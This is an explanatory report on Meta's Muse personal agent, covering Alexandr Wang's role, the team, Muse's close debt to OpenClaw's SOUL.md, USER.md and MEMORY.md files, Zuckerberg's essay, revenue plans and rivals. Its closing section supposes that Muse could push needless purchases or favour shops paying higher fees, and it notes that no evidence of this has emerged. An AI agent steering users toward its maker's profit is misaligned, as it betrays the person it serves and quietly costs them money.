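*A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes Wang as a 29-year-old who dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded Scale AI. The Star's *Scale AI’s Wang brings to Meta knowledge* (2025) reports that his parents and both older brothers have doctorates, and that he assured his parents he would go back to university, which he later called "a little white lie". In 2016 he and Lucy Guo applied to a start-up programme with a plan for an app to book doctors, the kind of task Muse now handles. Their company became Scale AI, which labels the data that other firms use to train AI models.

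Wang's wealth comes from Scale AI. Meta paid $14.3 billion in the 2025 deal that brought him to the company, and he reportedly received about $5 billion (赵, *Meta AI主管Alexandr Wang：为何我要做Muse*). 赵 calls the deal an acquisition, but Meta bought only 49% of Scale AI (Reece, 2026, *Muse’s mission*).

The partnership began in April 2025, shortly after Llama 4, Meta's previous family of models, got a lukewarm reception. Zuckerberg asked Wang for a call over WhatsApp, and they talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent a long memo advising him to rely on a small number of very good people. Zuckerberg was ready to rebuild the team and chose Wang to lead it.

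Opinion of that choice improved quickly. In June, Murphy's *Inside Alexandr Wang's bid to revive Meta's AI edge* still reported doubts about whether Wang could close the gap with rivals. By late September, Meta's market value had risen about $234 billion in five trading days, and 赵 quotes an investor who thought the expensive hire no longer looked so crazy. But the rise is weak evidence of what Muse will earn, because Meta also presented new glasses that week and investors were betting on income that Muse did not yet have.

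### Who is responsible for what

| Person | Position | Part in Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive | Sets the strategy and approves the spending |
| Alexandr Wang | Chief AI officer, head of Meta Superintelligence Labs | Leads the work on the models and the agent |
| Nat Friedman | Head of product at the labs | Shapes the product and oversees some of the agent security staff |
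| David Singleton | Vice president for the engineering of consumer products at the labs | Leads the engineers who build the app and the system behind it |

Wang described the project in an interview with the podcast host David Senra, translated into Chinese in 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026). Fewer than 200 people in total worked on the model and the product. Wang wanted a small team because he thinks products from large organisations often feel like a patchwork of different managers' ideas. More than 200 researchers report directly to him, which leaves him little time for any one of them.

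Friedman's position matters most for safety. According to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, Meta hired three founders of the security start-up Virtue AI, and two of them, Bo Li and Dawn Song, were to report to Friedman. Security specialists who work close to the product can fix problems sooner, but they may find it harder to delay a release that their own boss wants to ship.

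### Where the idea came from

Friedman was probably the first person at Meta Superintelligence Labs to use the open-source agent OpenClaw, early in 2026. After he told it he wanted to drink more water, it watched him through a camera and praised him when he did. Wang's first experiment was a psychological analysis, for which the agent questioned him repeatedly and drew on his email and photos. He compared the result to three years of therapy in a single conversation.

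In February, Wang and Friedman wrote memos to Meta's board. Wang argued that a personal agent might be the final form of consumer products, and one of Friedman's two memos was titled "Trust Is a Must". The team built a prototype within two weeks, then spent the next seven months working on its reliability, because it was occasionally impressive but usually didn't work well.

To measure progress, the team listed more than a hundred things a good personal agent should do and set a minimum score for each. Wang recalled many versions of the model that met about eighty of the minimums and missed twenty. A specially trained version of Muse Spark 1.3 was the first to meet them all. This is more careful than releasing a good demonstration, but Meta chose both the tests and the minimums. Employees were still reporting serious failures during launch week, so the minimums evidently allowed some.

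Wang argues that personal agents should take over what people have to do and leave them time for what they want to do. In early 2026, most of the industry was trying to catch up with Anthropic in agents for programmers. Wang thought Meta was better placed to build agents for private life, because people already use Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook for their friends and interests. This view is generous, since many people spend more time on those apps than they intend. It also suits Meta's business, because people who save an hour with Muse may spend some of it looking at Meta's ads.

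### What Meta admits about OpenClaw

Meta's interest in OpenClaw was public well before Muse launched. Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called ‘Hatch’* cited a report by The Information that Meta was planning a consumer version, partly because OpenClaw was "far too complicated for most non-technical users." Hatch was very likely an early name for Muse.

Two weeks after the launch, a question arose about whether Muse had copied from OpenClaw. 华尔街见闻's *上线12天跑赢ChatGPT，Meta爆款AI自曝老底，灵魂文件来自OpenClaw* describes how Ansh Nanda, a co-founder of an AI app, asked Muse to compare its own files with OpenClaw's public ones. OpenClaw keeps an agent's character and memory in ordinary text files: SOUL.md for its personality and limits, USER.md for the user's preferences, and MEMORY.md for what it should remember. According to Muse's output, it has files with the same names, and the main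 sentences in its SOUL.md are nearly identical to OpenClaw's.

Friedman didn't dispute Muse's report, which would be weak evidence on its own because language models can generate false information. When someone asked why the names and the text matched, he replied that Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, had got these things exactly right. He also wrote that Meta "built muse from scratch" and that OpenClaw had heavily inspired the product. In January he had bought hundreds of Mac minis so that the team could try OpenClaw and similar agents.

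Meta acknowledges that Muse's design draws heavily on OpenClaw but denies copying the program. Nobody outside Meta can check the denial, because Muse's source code isn't public. Meta's own contribution seems to be mostly the parts that make an agent practical for ordinary people, such as the machine in the cloud, the separate approval system and the simple app. The shared file format may even help users who leave Muse, because they can download the memory files and might be able to reuse them in OpenClaw with little work.

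Steinberger, meanwhile, had joined OpenAI in February.

### Zuckerberg's essay

Zuckerberg explained the purpose of this work on 10 August in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He promised everyone "an exceptionally capable personal agent" that works day and night on their health, career, finances and home. His own agent monitors his sleep, gives feedback on his training, plans recipes for him and his daughter, and orders the ingredients.

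The essay's larger argument, about power, is that the safest future is one in which as many people as possible have very capable AI. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, Zuckerberg writes, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He also concludes that Meta is the company mainly working towards that future.

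PPC Land, an advertising news site, points out that Zuckerberg compares one person having the technology with everyone having it, but leaves out the case in which everyone has some and a few have far more. His own plan could lead to that outcome, because basic versions would be free for billions of people, while those who want more computing power would get it through a "dynamic auction mechanism". Zuckerberg promises that the auction will give everyone the lowest possible price, but auction prices rise with demand, so two sides in a lawsuit could still have very unequal lawyers. If Meta ever replaces Muse's fixed monthly prices with such an auction, users will need a spending limit.

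### Three possible sources of income

Of these, Meta charges Muse's users only for subscriptions so far. Wang told Axios that the paid plans help cover computing costs, which sounds more like a way to limit losses on heavy users than a plan for large profits.

Meta expects more from purchases. On 8 September Wang said only that the company was exploring ways to earn from commerce. Reece quotes Zuckerberg as saying at Meta's Connect conference on 23 September that "over time we will profit by taking a small fee from transactions". He didn't give a rate in that passage or specify whether the shop or the customer would pay. If the fee were 2%, a user would have to spend $1,000 a month through Muse to bring in as much as a $20 subscription. Few people shop that much through an agent, but buying flights, insurance or a used car could get them to that amount sooner.

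Advertising is the third possibility. Muse shows no ads, and Meta has promised to keep conversations out of its ad systems. But Meta can keep that promise and still earn more from ads because of Muse, for instance when a business owner pays to run a campaign that the agent drafted.

The Jerusalem Post's *Zuckerberg launches 'personal superintelligence' plan, Muse agent* describes the agent as part of an attempt to make Meta less dependent on advertising. On the day of the conference, גלעד (2026) reported in *מטא מציגה עוזר אישי. האם הוא שווה את הזינוק במניה?* that experts found the financial model unclear and thought it might take a long time to produce revenue.

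### Income compared with spending

Meta expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and the computers in them, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, it had $31.08 billion in capital spending and earned $59.36 billion from advertising, according to PPC Land. Its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was only $784 million. By late October, free cash flow had turned negative, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026).

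Muse's subscription revenue is tiny next to these sums. If half a million people, about one in twenty of those who had set up the app by October, paid $20 a month, Meta would receive $30 million a quarter, roughly a thousandth of its capital spending in the second quarter.

Muse's revenue doesn't have to cover the cost of all those data centres, however, because the same investment supports Meta's advertising. PPC Land reports that Advantage+, Meta's automated system for running ad campaigns, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $75 billion a year. Better AI could justify much of the spending even if Muse never made a profit. Still, Wang told a podcast cited by Witman that Susan Li, the chief financial officer, took him aside several times in late 2025 to warn him that a failed model would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

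Muse's generous free allowance may not last. Meta can afford it as long as advertising pays, but a company short of cash has a reason to reduce it. People who rely on Muse for a business would benefit from a plan in case the free tier shrinks or the price doubles.

### Muse and its rivals

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, are the closest competitor. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through connected accounts. OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive plans and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

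| | Muse | Dots | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Free, or $20 or $100 a month | From $20 a month | Free software, but the user usually pays for the model |
| Access | An app, the web or WhatsApp | A paid OpenAI subscription | The user installs it and maintains it |
| Reach | More than 10 million people set up in the US and Canada by October | No separate figure; OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users in all | Mainly developers and programmers |

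The figure for OpenAI comes from its own *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Wang gives a larger figure for Meta, whose apps reach 3.5 billion people a day. Neither company can count the people in its figure as users of its agent, but each can advertise its agent to them at almost no cost.

Muse's clearest advantage is that people can try it for free. Its technology is less unusual than the publicity suggests. Reece notes that ChatGPT Work, an earlier OpenAI product, also gave each user a small cloud server, but hardly anyone knew about it. Dots may cost nothing extra for someone who already pays OpenAI $20 a month. Trying Muse and Dots on the same harmless errand is a better way to compare them than any ranking. OpenClaw suits people who want to run the agent on their own computer and know how to secure it. Grok Bot and an agent from the start-up Instinct compete for the same users.

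### How Meta's incentives affect trust

A fee on purchases gives Meta a reason to want more of them. Muse makes suggestions without being asked, and it may have information showing that its user has started running and that their shoes are three years old. A suggestion to buy new shoes could be useful, but Meta would earn a fee from the sale even if it wasn't, and would earn nothing if Muse suggested waiting until spring. Meta would also have a reason to favour shops that paid a higher fee, though no evidence has emerged that Muse does this.

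Reece thinks the fee on completed purchases is better than advertising in one respect, because it gives Meta less reason to waste users' time. Social networks funded by ads try to hold people's attention, with effects he considers harmful. But he also thinks that privacy matters even more with an agent, and that Meta's influence would now extend to nearly everything people do on the web.

Meta responds that a disloyal agent would fail. In his essay, Zuckerberg writes that Meta wants agents to "share a person's goals and values, not our company's", and argues that billions of people will adopt agents only if they can trust them. This argument has some force, because people who catch Muse recommending overpriced shoes can switch to Dots within minutes. It is weaker when the bias is small. A user who pays $6 too much for a coffee grinder will probably never notice, and millions of such purchases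 would be worth a lot to Meta.

A published rule that Muse ignores fees when it compares shops would be a better safeguard than competition alone, especially if outsiders could test it. The essay contains no such rule and never mentions advertising, which pays for Muse today. Subscribing may not remove the conflict, because Zuckerberg did not limit the fee to people who use Muse for free in his remarks at the conference.
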